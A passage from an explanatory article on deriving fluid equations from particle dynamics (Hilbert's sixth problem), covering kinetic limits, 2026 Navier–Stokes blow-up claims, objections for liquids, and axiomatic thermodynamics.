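This is a local Maxwellian. At each place the velocities have the distribution of a gas at equilibrium, but ρ, u and T can differ from one place to another and change over time. For this f, the momentum flux is ρu ⊗ u plus a pressure p = ρT that acts equally in all directions, and E = ρ(dT + |u|²)/2. The conservation laws become the compressible Euler equations:

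∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0
∂(ρu)/∂t + ∇·(ρu ⊗ u) + ∇p = 0
∂E/∂t + ∇·((E + p)u) = 0.

The relation p = ρT is the ideal gas law, in units where a ball's mass and Boltzmann's constant are 1.

This argument assumes that f settles down to a Maxwellian. Hilbert indicated how to justify the assumption in his 1912 paper on the Boltzmann equation. Let δ = 1/α, which is proportional to the mean free path, and look for a solution of the form

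f = F₀ + δF₁ + δ²F₂ + ….

Put the series into the Boltzmann equation and collect the terms with the same power of δ. The largest terms give Q(F₀, F₀) = 0, so F₀ is a local Maxwellian with ρ, u and T still unknown. The next terms give

∂F₀/∂t + v·∇ₓF₀ = Q(F₀, F₁) + Q(F₁, F₀).

The right-hand side describes collisions between the balls of F₀ and those of F₁. These collisions also conserve mass, momentum and energy, so the right-hand side integrates to zero when multiplied by 1, v or |v|²/2. F₁ can exist only if the left-hand side does too. This condition gives the compressible Euler equations for ρ, u and T. Each later term in the series similarly leads to a linear version of these equations.

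The series does not converge in general, so a proof has to stop after finitely many terms and bound the remainder. Russel Caflisch did this in 1980 with the seven terms F₀ to F₆. Yan Guo, Juhi Jang and Ning Jiang, and later Jiang with two other co-authors, extended his result. In the version that Deng, Hani and Ma use, the gas starts from the sum of the seven terms plus a perturbation of size δ³. The Boltzmann solution then stays within about δ^(3/2) of that sum for as long as the Euler solution is smooth.

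Guo, Jang and Jiang assumed that the highest temperature in the gas is less than twice the lowest. Deng and his co-authors write that a more refined analysis removes this assumption, and they point to a method, but the March 2025 version does not carry out the analysis. For gases with larger temperature differences, an expert would therefore have to fill in a step in the proof of their Euler theorem.

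### How to keep the viscosity

The Euler equations have no viscosity. In a gas, viscosity comes from molecules that carry their momentum into neighbouring layers of the flow. They travel about one mean free path before they collide, so the viscosity is proportional to δ and disappears as δ goes to zero.

The effect of viscosity depends on the Reynolds number, which is the flow speed times the size of the flow, divided by the viscosity. Since the viscosity is proportional to δ, the flow speed must also be proportional to δ to preserve this effect. The Reynolds number then stays fixed. The fluid takes a time of about 1/δ to cross the box at this speed, so one also has to follow it for that long.

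Isabelle Gallagher and Isabelle Tristani proved the result that Deng, Hani and Ma use for this case. It starts from a gas close to equilibrium,

f₀ = M₀ [1 + δ(ρ₀(x)(2 + d − |v|²)/2 + v·u₀(x))] + a much smaller term,

where M₀ is the Maxwellian with density 1, temperature 1 and no flow. Integrating over v gives the density 1 + δρ₀ and, to first order in δ, the flow velocity δu₀ and the temperature 1 − δρ₀. The denser regions are cooler by the same proportion, which makes the pressure uniform to first order. Otherwise, pressure differences would set off sound waves, which would cross the box about 1/δ times while the fluid crossed it once.

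With time measured in units of 1/δ, u and ρ then follow the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations:

∂u/∂t + u·∇u = −∇p + μ₁Δu
∂ρ/∂t + u·∇ρ = μ₂Δρ
∇·u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law for a viscous fluid. The second describes how heat moves with the flow and spreads by conduction according to Fourier's law. It is written in terms of ρ, which is minus the temperature. The third is the condition that the fluid is incompressible. The viscosity μ₁ and the conduction constant μ₂ are positive numbers that depend only on the dimension, so they can be calculated from kinetic theory without measurement.

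No similar limit leads to the compressible Navier–Stokes equations with a fixed viscosity. In a hard-sphere gas that flows about as fast as its molecules move, viscosity adds only a correction of order δ to the Euler equations.

### Why the two halves did not fit

By 1980, Lanford had derived the Boltzmann equation from colliding balls, and Caflisch had derived the Euler equations from the Boltzmann equation. Nobody could combine the two results to derive the Euler equations from colliding balls, because Lanford's theorem covers too short a time.

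To see this, measure time and length in units of 1/α, so that s = αt and y = αx. Both terms on the left of the Boltzmann equation then gain a factor α, which cancels the α on the right. So solving the equation with collision rate α for one unit of time is the same as solving it with collision rate 1 for a time α, in a box α times as wide. Reaching the Euler equations therefore requires a derivation that holds for a time α at collision rate 1, as α grows without limit.

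Up to a constant factor, each ball collides α times per unit of time, but Lanford's theorem covers only a period so short that most balls have not yet collided. That period shrinks like 1/α, so in the limit of large α the fluid has no time to move. The Navier–Stokes equations are harder to derive because one has to follow the gas for a time α. Each ball then collides about α² times, or a million times if α is 1,000.

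The long-time theorem closes the gap for any fixed α, provided that the Boltzmann equation has a suitable solution. The results on the hydrodynamic limit show that, when δ is small, such a solution exists, is close to the fluid one, and stays below a bell curve for as long as the fluid solution is smooth.

### Theorems 2 and 3

Theorem 1 of the 2025 preprint is the long-time result for the periodic box, and Theorems 2 and 3 combine it with the fluid limits. In Theorems 2 and 3, about α/ε^(d−1) balls move in a box of side 1, in two or three dimensions. The balls start out independent, and nothing outside the box acts on them.

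| | Theorem 2 | Theorem 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gas | Close to uniform and at rest, with nearly uniform pressure | A local Maxwellian with smooth ρ, u and T, plus the corrections from Hilbert's expansion |
| Flow speed | About δ | Comparable to the speed of the balls |
| Time covered | T/δ | T |
| Collisions per ball | About 1/δ² | About 1/δ |
| Fluid equations | Incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier | Compressible Euler |
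| Error in the density for one ball | Of order δ^(3/2) | Of order δ |

T is any time up to which the fluid equations have a smooth solution. The errors are averaged over positions and velocities, and the bounds on them hold uniformly over the whole time covered.

Theorem 2 follows quickly from two other results. Let f₁ be the density for one ball, f the Boltzmann solution, and g the Navier–Stokes–Fourier form of the gas. Theorem 1 shows that f₁ differs from f by at most ε^θ, and Gallagher and Tristani's result shows that f differs from g by at most a constant times δ^(3/2). Adding the two bounds gives the error in the table.

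The flow is only of size δ, so recovering the fluid's velocity requires dividing by δ, which makes the error about ε^(θ/4)/δ + δ^(1/2). The second term vanishes as δ goes to 0, but the first vanishes only if ε shrinks much faster than δ.

For this reason the order of the limits matters. The simplest approach is to let ε go to 0 with α fixed, which gives the Boltzmann equation, and then let α go to infinity. One can also take both limits together, but Theorem 2, with T = 1, then requires α² to stay far below the square root of log|log ε|. If we ignore the constant in this condition, a rate of only α = 10 would require ε to be smaller than exp(−e^10,000). Deng, Hani and Ma think the condition would be hard to improve with their methods.

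Both theorems also have a second part, about a single gas instead of the probabilities for one ball. It uses a smooth function ψ that is large in one region of the box and small elsewhere. In Theorem 2, the average of ψ(x_j)v_j over all the balls, divided by δ, depends on the random starting state, but it converges in probability to ∫ ψu dx, meaning the chance that it differs from this integral by more than any fixed amount goes to 0. The density converges in the same way, and so does the temperature in Theorem 3.

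The step from probabilities to a single gas works as it does for Lanford's theorem, except that the averages have to leave out the very rare balls with extremely high speeds. This is because a bound on the average error in f₁ does not rule out a few balls fast enough to distort the mean velocity.

### While the fluid stays smooth

Theorems 2 and 3 both begin by fixing a smooth solution of the fluid equations, and neither shows how long one lasts.

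Smooth solutions of the compressible Euler equations often break down. In a simplified one-dimensional gas, for example, each bit of fluid keeps its own speed. If the speed initially falls by s for every unit of length, the faster fluid behind catches up with the slower fluid in front after a time 1/s, and the velocity then jumps from one value to another at a single point. In a real gas this is a shock wave, like the one that causes a sonic boom. Theorem 3 covers the gas until the first shock forms.

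In two dimensions, the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations have smooth solutions for all time, so T in Theorem 2 can be as large as we like, and can even grow slowly as ε and δ go to 0. In three dimensions, a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Whether it can later "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without bound in a finite time, had been an open question since Jean Leray's work of 1934.

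Leray proved that the equations have weak solutions, which satisfy them in a looser sense and continue past any singularity. Starting with Claude Bardos, François Golse and David Levermore, several mathematicians have derived weak solutions of fluid equations from weak solutions of the Boltzmann equation. The step from the Boltzmann equation to fluids can therefore continue past a singularity, at least in this weaker sense. The step from atoms to the Boltzmann equation cannot, because the long-time theorem requires a Boltzmann solution that stays below a bell curve.

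### The blow-up claims of 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute made the three-dimensional question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Proving any one of the four statements in its official description would settle the problem. Under statements A and B, a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth when no outside force acts, in unbounded space and in a periodic box respectively. Under C and D, some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth force in those same two settings.

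If a force is allowed, a mathematician can choose almost any flow, put it into the Navier–Stokes equations and call whatever is left over the force. It is hard to find a flow that becomes infinitely fast while that force stays smooth.

In early September 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced such flows for three related equations, including the three-dimensional incompressible Euler equations. With considerable help from AI systems, they built on a method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had needed rougher forces. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained that the method repeatedly adds small, localized, high-frequency ripples to the flow. The existing flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the next one is added. Alpöge and Buckmaster had their arguments checked in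 Lean, a computer language that lets software verify every logical step of a proof.

Hours later, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations themselves can blow up. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked together to find it. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up without limit, although its total energy stays finite. The terms of the equation become very large but nearly cancel, so the force stays smooth. This would establish statements C and D. OpenAI also announced a blow-up of the incompressible Euler equations without any force, and said that it did not intend to claim the prize.

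Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the Lean code with OpenAI's written paper and found that they contain different arguments. In one lemma, for example, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the code needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But the Lean check does not verify the written proof, which needs refereeing like any other. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add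 up*.

Even if the forced result is correct, it does not limit Theorem 2. No outside force acts on the balls, so the theorem leads to the fluid equations without a force term, and solutions of those equations could still stay smooth forever.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a smooth flow can blow up with no outside force. This would be stronger than OpenAI's result, since a force of zero is also a smooth force. If the blow-up also happens in a periodic box, Theorem 2 would cover some three-dimensional flows only for a limited time.

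There is much less evidence for this claim so far. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that Alpöge and Buckmaster have not yet released. Nobody outside the team had checked the result when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared later that month. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the November results by how well mathematicians have digested them. He puts this one behind a blow-up result for the unforced Euler equations by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, which has both a human-readable proof and a Lean version.

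Official recognition would take longer. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the prize rules require that a solution appear in a qualifying publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it.

A singularity would not contradict the derivation from particles. Theorem 2 would still apply up to any time before the blow-up, although δ may have to be smaller the closer that time is to the blow-up. The flow speed in the gas is δu, so for any particular δ, the flow would approach the speed of sound once u reached about 1/δ, a finite value. From then on the gas would no longer behave as an incompressible fluid, but the balls would go on colliding as before.

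## Do the theorems describe real gases and liquids?

The fluid theorems of Deng, Hani and Ma concern an ideal gas whose molecules take up a vanishing share of the space. Air is physically close to such a gas, although everyday quantities of it fall far outside the theorems' conditions. Liquids do not resemble it, and the best result for them so far requires adding a little randomness to Newton's laws.

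### A cubic metre of air

A limit theorem is about a sequence of gases with ever smaller molecules, but real molecules have a fixed size. To apply the theorem to one particular gas, we need an error bound or a condition that the gas can meet. Deng, Hani and Ma give the condition

α × A × t ≪ √(log|log ε|),

where ε is the diameter of a ball, A bounds the size of the Boltzmann solution, t is the time covered, and each factor on the left counts as at least 1. The sign ≪ means "much smaller than". How much smaller depends on a constant that they do not specify.

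In a box one metre wide, air has about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules of diameter 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, so the collision rate α = Nε² is about 3.4 million. On the right-hand side, |log ε| is about 21.7, its logarithm is about 3.1, and the square root of that is about 1.8. Even if the unknown constant were 1, air would exceed the limit by a factor of about two million. The fluid theorems have a stricter condition, with α × αT on the left, which is about 10¹³ for T = 1.

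Choosing a smaller box doesn't help much. The collision rate is proportional to the width of the box, so it falls to 1 when the box is about 0.3 micrometres wide. That box holds about 600,000 molecules, and each travels about a quarter of its width between collisions, so the air inside does not behave like a fluid. Keeping the cubic metre and pumping out all but about three ten-millionths of the air gives the same result.

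The double logarithm arises because the proof divides time into layers. Each layer must be shorter than the mean free time, so the number of layers grows in proportion to α × A × t. The proof also caps the sizes of the clusters and correlated groups it follows. The cap is |log ε| in the last layer, and each step back to an earlier layer raises it to the power (10d)², which is 900 in three dimensions. For air, one step back gives a cap of about 10^1,200, which is too large to restrict anything. The argument works only if the caps stay far below 1/ε in every layer, which allows at most about log|log ε| layers. Other constants in the proof grow even faster with the number of layers and reduce this limit to its square root. The authors therefore expect the condition to be hard to improve.

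The condition therefore reflects the method of proof and is no reason to doubt that air follows the Boltzmann equation, but the theorem does not prove that it does. For coin tosses, the bound 1/(4nε²) is informative after a few thousand tosses. A comparable result for gases might have an error of order αε, or about a tenth of a percent for a cubic metre of air.

The theorems also assume a periodic box, which has no walls. They therefore do not cover friction in a pipe or drag on a wing, which arise where molecules bounce off a solid surface.

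### Gao's two objections

A month after the fluid theorems appeared, Shan Gao, a philosopher of science at Shanxi University, argued in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) that they do not describe fluids. Gao accepts that the mathematics is rigorous but sees two physical flaws.

The first is that the gas never becomes dense. The balls fill a share of the box proportional to αε. Gao considers three ways in which α can grow as ε shrinks:

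- If α grows more slowly than 1/ε, the share goes to zero and the gas stays dilute.
- If α grows faster than 1/ε, the box would have to hold more balls than can fit.
- If α equals c/ε for a constant c, the share stays near c. The system can then be as dense as a liquid, but the Boltzmann equation no longer applies.

The proof applies only to the first case. Gao says that true fluids need a high density and that the theorems describe "a rescaled gas model rather than a true continuum".

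Deng and colleagues state that their scaling corresponds to "the setting of dilute gases", and they claim to have resolved Hilbert's problem only for the route through Boltzmann's kinetic theory. Gao's definition of a fluid excludes air, whose molecules fill less than a thousandth of the space, yet engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft wings. A gas behaves as a continuum when its mean free path is much shorter than the distances over which the flow changes, even if its molecules are far apart. Gao is right about liquids, though, and Hilbert asked for the laws of motion of continua in general, including water.

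Gao's second objection is that the derivation is circular. Molecular chaos fails in a dense system, because balls that have collided are likely to collide again. He argues that letting α go to infinity makes the gas dense, which undermines the Boltzmann equation established in the first step. This objection is much weaker than his first, because αε goes to zero however the theorems combine the two limits, and so does the fraction of space the balls fill. Gao also describes the proof as enforcing molecular chaos, but it assumes independence only at the start and proves it at later times.

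The second objection still applies to liquids, because the Boltzmann equation does not hold in them. Suppose a ball has just collided with another and travels one mean free path before its next collision. The chance that it then heads straight back to the ball it first hit is roughly the square of the ratio of the diameter to the mean free path, up to a factor of about 4. For air this is around one in a hundred thousand. In a liquid the two lengths are comparable, so such returns are common and the proof's strategy, which depends on recollisions being rare, fails.

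Gao suggests starting from the Enskog equation instead, which extends Boltzmann's equation to denser gases. It keeps the distance ε between the centres of two colliding balls and raises the collision rate to account for the space other balls occupy. But the Enskog equation also assumes that balls about to collide have independent velocities, so someone would first have to derive it from mechanics.

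### What changes in a liquid

The compressible Euler equations in the theorems contain the ideal gas law, p = ρT. In a gas, molecules carry momentum mainly by flying from place to place. When two balls collide, momentum also jumps from one centre to the other, across a distance ε. This adds to the pressure, and the law for hard balls begins

p = ρT (1 + 4φ + …),

where φ is the volume fraction. For hard balls at the density of air, the correction is about a quarter of a percent. In the Boltzmann–Grad limit φ goes to zero, so the correction disappears. Forces between molecules do not change this, provided their range shrinks along with ε.

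In liquid water the correction is not small, and the molecules also attract one another strongly enough to hold the liquid together.

| | Air | Liquid water |
|---|---|---|
| Share of space that the molecules fill | Less than 0.1% | More than a third |
| Pressure according to p = ρT | 1 atmosphere | About 1,300 atmospheres |
| Actual pressure in an open container | 1 atmosphere | 1 atmosphere |
| Expansion when heated by 1 °C at room temperature | 0.34% | 0.02% |
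| Viscosity when heated from 20 to 100 °C | Rises by about a fifth | Falls by about 70% |

The gap is easier to overlook because the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations have the same form for water as for air. The theorem for these equations assumes a gas whose density falls by the same proportion as its temperature rises, which explains the 0.34% in the table. The theorem's viscosity also comes from molecules that fly between layers of the flow. In a liquid, neighbouring molecules pass on momentum mostly through the forces between them, and heating weakens this transfer. So although water obeys the equations, the theorem doesn't explain why.

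### From particles to dense fluids in one step

One can leave out the Boltzmann equation, keep the molecules' real forces and density, and look at a region L times wider for L times as long. Relative to the region, the molecules' diameter shrinks like 1/L and the collision rate grows like L, so the volume fraction stays fixed, as in Gao's third case.

Mass, momentum and energy are conserved at any density. As in the derivation from the Boltzmann equation, the conservation laws contain averages that must be written in terms of density, velocity and temperature. If every small region contains many molecules and is close to thermal equilibrium, the average momentum flux contains the equilibrium pressure p(ρ, T), which depends on the forces between the molecules. The conservation laws then become the compressible Euler equations with that pressure. *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical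 Limit of Particle Systems* (2026) concludes that the direct limit gives the Euler equations for real fluids when there are no shocks or boundaries. It adds that the Boltzmann route may be accurate only in very special regimes and leads to different Euler equations.

The hard part is proving that the small regions are close to equilibrium. Charles Morrey derived the Euler equations in this way in 1955, but he had to assume properties of the particles' later distribution that nobody has been able to verify. In 1993 Stefano Olla, S. R. S. Varadhan and Horng-Tzer Yau proved the result for smooth flows after changing the mechanics. They let nearby particles exchange momentum at random, conserving total momentum and energy, and altered the formula for kinetic energy so that velocities stay bounded. The strength of this noise goes to zero in the limit, and the noise does not appear in the fluid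 equations.

The noise ensures that the particles conserve nothing besides mass, momentum and energy. Equal hard rods on a line conserve more, because they swap velocities when they collide. The number of rods with each velocity therefore never changes, and the velocities never settle into a bell curve. *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems* cites the rods as a system that has a limit on the Euler scale, but that limit has a separate conservation law for every velocity, not just laws for mass, momentum and energy.

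Nobody expects molecules in three dimensions to behave like the rods. But the argument requires that an unbounded dense fluid obeying Newton's laws have no steady states other than ordinary equilibrium, and mathematicians cannot yet prove this. Sinai's theorem about two discs and its extensions to more balls don't prove it, because they concern a fixed number of balls over infinitely long times.

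Even less is known about viscosity in dense fluids. The Green–Kubo formula expresses it as an integral over time that measures how long random fluctuations in the momentum flux persist at equilibrium. Physicists evaluate the formula by computer simulation, but nobody has proved that the integral is finite for particles that obey Newton's laws. A theorem for liquids comparable to the one for dilute gases would also have to settle this question.

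### Does the Boltzmann equation lead to the usual fluid equations?

Some mathematicians have doubts about dilute gases too, at the step from the Boltzmann equation to fluids. Gorban and Karlin (2013), in *Hilbert's 6th Problem: Exact and Approximate Hydrodynamic Manifolds for Kinetic Equations*, divide this step into three questions and answer each of them briefly:

1. Do the solutions of a kinetic equation include some that obey closed equations for density, velocity and temperature? Sometimes.
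2. Are these the Euler or Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations? Not always.
3. Do other solutions approach them after a short time? Possibly.

They agree that the answers are essentially positive in the limit where both the mean free path and the ratio of the flow speed to the speed of sound go to zero, which they describe as "almost no flow at all". This description fits Theorem 2 in one sense, because a flow speed of about δ in a cubic metre of air is a tenth of a millimetre per second. A breeze of one metre per second corresponds to u of about 10,000 in the theorem's units, which the theorem allows only for a much smaller δ.

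Their doubts rest on simplified kinetic equations that they can solve exactly. In the simplest, p and u are small deviations of the pressure and velocity from equilibrium, and σ is the extra stress that arises because the gas is not quite Maxwellian:

∂p/∂t = −(5/3) ∂u/∂x
∂u/∂t = −∂p/∂x − ∂σ/∂x
∂σ/∂t = −(4/3) ∂u/∂x − σ/δ.

The last term pulls σ back towards zero over a time δ, as collisions do. To get fluid equations, one has to write σ in terms of p and u. Solving the third equation by repeated substitution gives

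σ = −(4/3) (δ ∂u/∂x + δ² ∂²p/∂x² + (δ³/3) ∂³u/∂x³ + …).

The first term is ordinary viscosity. The second does not appear in the Navier–Stokes equations. If we stop after it and calculate how the energy of the gas changes, the energy turns out to contain an additional part,

(2/5) δ² ∫ (∂p/∂x)² dx,

which the gas stores wherever the pressure varies. In 1901 the Dutch mathematician Diederik Korteweg had put similar terms into his equations to describe surface tension between a liquid and its vapour, where molecules attract one another. *Beyond Navier–Stokes equations* (2017) therefore speaks of the capillarity of an ideal gas, although nothing in an ideal gas attracts anything. The effect arises because σ takes time to adjust.

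Truncating the series at any particular term is unreliable, so Gorban and Karlin sum all of it. For sound waves much longer than the mean free path, the sum agrees with Navier–Stokes, and a wave with wavenumber k decays at the rate (2/3)δk². As the waves get shorter, the true rate levels off at 2/(9δ). Gorban and Karlin find this levelling-off in every model they can solve. The classical equations cannot reproduce it, so they think the answer to Hilbert's question may be negative for compressible flow. In some more complicated models, the fluid variables become entangled with others, and closed equations for short waves no longer exist. They conjecture that this does not happen for the Boltzmann equation.

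None of this contradicts Theorem 3, which fixes a smooth flow and then lets δ go to zero, so that both δ²∂²p/∂x² and the viscosity vanish. For air flowing around an object a millimetre wide, δ is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, and that term is of the order of a hundred million times smaller than the pressure. Gorban and Karlin's results matter for gases in microscopic channels or at high altitude, where the mean free path is comparable to the size of the flow. They also show that the Euler equations are only the first approximation to what the Boltzmann equation predicts.

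Shocks are harder to dismiss because the velocity changes by a fixed amount over a few mean free paths. This makes ∂u/∂x about 1/δ and ∂²p/∂x² about 1/δ², so both terms in σ are of size 1, however small δ is. Building on the exact solutions, the mathematician Marshall Slemrod argued that the capillarity terms need not vanish in the limit, and that "Hilbert's program will fail" because of them. According to Gorban, Slemrod thinks the classical limit fails in the most interesting cases and proposes to replace it with Korteweg's equations.

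The evidence so far is mixed. *The Limit of the Boltzmann Equation to the Euler Equations* (2011) and *Hydrodynamic Limit of the Boltzmann Equation toward Generic Riemann Solutions with Shocks* (2026) address shocks in their simplest setting, the Riemann problem. The gas starts in one uniform state to the left of a plane and another to the right, as when a membrane bursts between high and low pressure in a tube. The solution of the Euler equations can combine a shock, an expanding wave, and a jump in density and temperature that drifts with the gas. Both papers aim to justify the ordinary Euler equations in this setting, which counts against Slemrod's claim as a general rule. But in a Riemann problem the shock exists from the start. The 2026 paper says that the case of a smooth flow that steepens into a shock seems largely open, and it calls Slemrod's position a critical viewpoint rather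 than a settled consensus. The long-time theorem doesn't extend past the moment when a shock forms either, so a derivation from particles would be incomplete for such flows even if Slemrod is wrong.

### Fluids defined by their symmetries

Physicists have meanwhile found an approach that covers water as easily as air. Quanta Magazine's *Theory of Fluids Enters the 21st Century* described it in August 2026 as the result of twenty years' work. The approach uses a method that Kenneth Wilson developed for magnets in the 1970s. A physicist lists a system's symmetries, the changes that leave it the same, and writes down every term they allow. Most of these terms become negligible at large scales, and the few that remain form the theory.

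The symmetry that distinguishes a fluid from a solid is that one can swap parcels of it at no cost in energy. In a solid this would tear or strain the material. Alberto Nicolis and his colleagues showed how the Euler equations follow. If rearranging the parcels costs nothing, the energy cannot depend on which parcel is where or on how a region has been sheared. It can depend only on how tightly the fluid is packed. For a fluid without viscosity whose energy per unit volume is F(ρ), the pressure is

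p = ρF′(ρ) − F(ρ),

and F can be any reasonable function. The ideal gas law has no special status here, so the result applies to liquids too.

Viscosity needs more than this, because the terms that ought to describe it, those with one more derivative, drop out of the equations of motion or can be removed by redefining the variables (*Effective Field Theories for Material Media*, 2026). In 2015 Hong Liu, Michael Crossley and Paolo Glorioso got around the problem with a technique from quantum physics. They described the fluid by two copies, one running forwards in time and one backwards, and required a symmetry that exchanges the copies, reverses time and adjusts for the temperature. The Navier–Stokes equations follow at large scales. *Topological sigma models & dissipative hydrodynamics* (Haehl, Loganayagam and Rangamani, 2015) outlined a related theory, in which a symmetry links the fluid's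 random fluctuations to its dissipation of energy. This link guarantees a local form of the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists used to add that law to the fluid equations by hand, and *Developments in quasihydrodynamics* (2024) lists deriving it from the theory as a main advantage of the method.

The symmetry argument is closer than the particle theorems to the axiom systems Hilbert described in Paris, because it starts from a short list of assumptions and shows which equations depend on which. But it is much further from the limit he asked for. Wilson's method fixes the form of the surviving terms but not their size, so F and the viscosity have to come from measurement or another theory, whereas Deng, Hani and Ma can calculate the viscosity of their gas from the collisions alone. The argument also assumes that the fluid has a temperature everywhere, as Morrey did, and Olla, Varadhan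 and Yau had to add noise to prove this. And physicists derive the equations without the error bounds a mathematician would want.

Unlike the limit theorems, the symmetry theory includes the random fluctuations of real fluids. Averages do not fluctuate with infinitely many particles, but a cubic micrometre of air holds only about 25 million molecules, so its density varies randomly by about 0.02%. Luca Delacrétaz of the University of Chicago used the theory to show that such fluctuations slow the spread of heat through a liquid in the first few moments. According to Quanta Magazine, the effect is far too small to measure in water but is larger in quantum systems with few particles.

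## How far have axioms reached in the rest of physics?

Several other physical theories have axiom systems much like the ones Hilbert described in Paris. In thermodynamics and quantum mechanics, short lists of axioms yield theorems that physicists rely on. Hilbert's own axioms for gravitation and matter worked only for gravitation. Quantum field theory, the theory of elementary particles, has had good axioms since the 1950s, but mathematicians and physicists still argue about whether anyone has found a realistic example that satisfies them.

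### Thermodynamics

In 1909 the Greek mathematician Constantin Carathéodory published axioms for thermodynamics that do not assume the concept of heat. Textbooks usually take heat and temperature for granted and derive entropy from the efficiency of heat engines. Carathéodory's axioms instead use adiabatic processes, in which the surroundings act on an insulated system only mechanically, for example by moving a piston or turning a paddle. According to his main axiom, every state has other states arbitrarily close to it that no adiabatic process can reach from it.

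A gas that changes slightly absorbs the heat dU + p dV, where U is its energy, p its pressure and V its volume. Over a longer change the total depends on the route, so heat is not a property of the gas. Carathéodory proved from his axiom that one can divide this expression by a temperature T and get the change in a quantity S that depends only on the state. For a mole of a gas such as helium, U = (3/2)RT and p = RT/V, where R is the gas constant, so

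(dU + p dV)/T = (3/2) R dT/T + R dV/V = d[R log(T^(3/2) V)].

The quantity in brackets is the entropy. Slow compression leaves it unchanged, stirring raises it, and no adiabatic process lowers it. The nearby states that a system cannot reach adiabatically are therefore those with slightly less entropy. For a single gas, the expression has only two variables, so it always has a suitable divisor. The axiom is needed to guarantee one for systems with three or more variables, such as two gases in thermal contact.

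Carathéodory's proof uses calculus and assumes that everything varies smoothly, an assumption that fails at the point where water begins to boil. In 1926 Max Planck objected that nobody had ever tested by experiment which neighbouring states are reachable.

The mathematical physicists Elliott Lieb and Jakob Yngvason removed the calculus in 1999. In *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, they take the ordering of states as their starting point. They write X ≺ Y if some process leads from X to Y and has no other net effect on the surroundings than an exchange of energy with a mechanical source, such as a weight that moves up or down. The process may be as violent as an explosion. They also write tX for a copy of the system scaled by a factor t, and (X, Y) for two systems side by side. Their six basic axioms are:

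1. X ≺ X for every state X.
2. If X ≺ Y and Y ≺ Z, then X ≺ Z.
3. If X ≺ X′ and Y ≺ Y′, then (X, Y) ≺ (X′, Y′).
4. If X ≺ Y, then tX ≺ tY for every t > 0.
5. One can divide X into the parts tX and (1 − t)X and put them together again.
6. If one can get from X to Y with the help of arbitrarily small amounts of other systems, one can also do it without them.

Lieb and Yngvason need one more assumption, the comparison hypothesis. For any two states of the same system, it must be possible to get from at least one to the other. Many orderings lack this property. In a family tree, for example, neither of two cousins is a descendant of the other. They call the hypothesis "not at all obvious physically", though conventional thermodynamics depends on it.

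They proved that the six axioms and the comparison hypothesis together are equivalent to the existence of an entropy function S. For states with the same amounts of the same substances, X ≺ Y exactly when S(X) ≤ S(Y). The entropy of a combined system is the sum of the entropies of its parts, and doubling a system doubles its entropy. The function is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero.

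The proof constructs S explicitly. Choose two reference states X₀ ≺ X₁ such that one cannot get back from X₁ to X₀. Then S(X) is the largest share λ for which

((1 − λ)X₀, λX₁) ≺ X.

Let X₀ be a kilogram of water at 0 °C, X₁ a kilogram at 100 °C, and X a kilogram at 50 °C. Mixing half a kilogram each of cold and hot water gives X, so λ is at least 0.5. A perfect engine running between the cold and hot water can start with 0.461 kilograms of cold water and 0.539 of hot, lift a weight with the 16 kilojoules of surplus energy, and leave all the water at 50 °C. No process can reach X from a larger share of hot water, so S(X) = 0.539 on a scale where S(X₀) = 0 and S(X₁) = 1.

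Lieb and Yngvason then derive the comparison hypothesis from nine further axioms, mostly about simple systems and thermal contact, and obtain temperature as a by-product. The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink points out in *Bluff your way in the second law of thermodynamics* that they need fifteen axioms partly because they prove so much, including that entropy is additive and essentially unique.

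*The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Lieb and Yngvason's summary of their work, describes the second law as one of the few laws of physics for which "no deviation, however tiny, is permitted". But the law in this form covers only equilibrium states and does not determine how fast a process runs. The axioms also assume that one can scale systems and combine them freely, which is not true of a star, because gravity acts between all its parts and half a star is not a smaller copy of the whole. According to *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), when the parts of a system are correlated, Boltzmann's entropy may satisfy the axioms only approximately, for very large systems. The axioms also do not explain why matter made of molecules obeys them, which was the subject of Boltzmann's H-theorem.

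### Gravitation

Hilbert presented his axioms for gravitation and matter to the Göttingen academy on 20 November 1915. As the historian Tilman Sauer describes in *The Relativity of Discovery* (1999), there are two:

- **The world function.** A quantity H determines the laws of physics. Its integral over a region of space and time is the action, and the fields that occur in nature are those for which a small change in the fields leaves the action unchanged to first order. H depends on ten gravitational potentials, which fix the distances and times between neighbouring events, and on four electromagnetic potentials. It may also contain the first derivatives of all of them, and the second derivatives of the gravitational ones.
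- **General invariance.** H has the same value in every system of coordinates.

Mechanics had used variational principles for over a century. A thrown ball, for instance, follows the path for which the integral of kinetic minus potential energy over time does not change, to first order, under small variations of the path.

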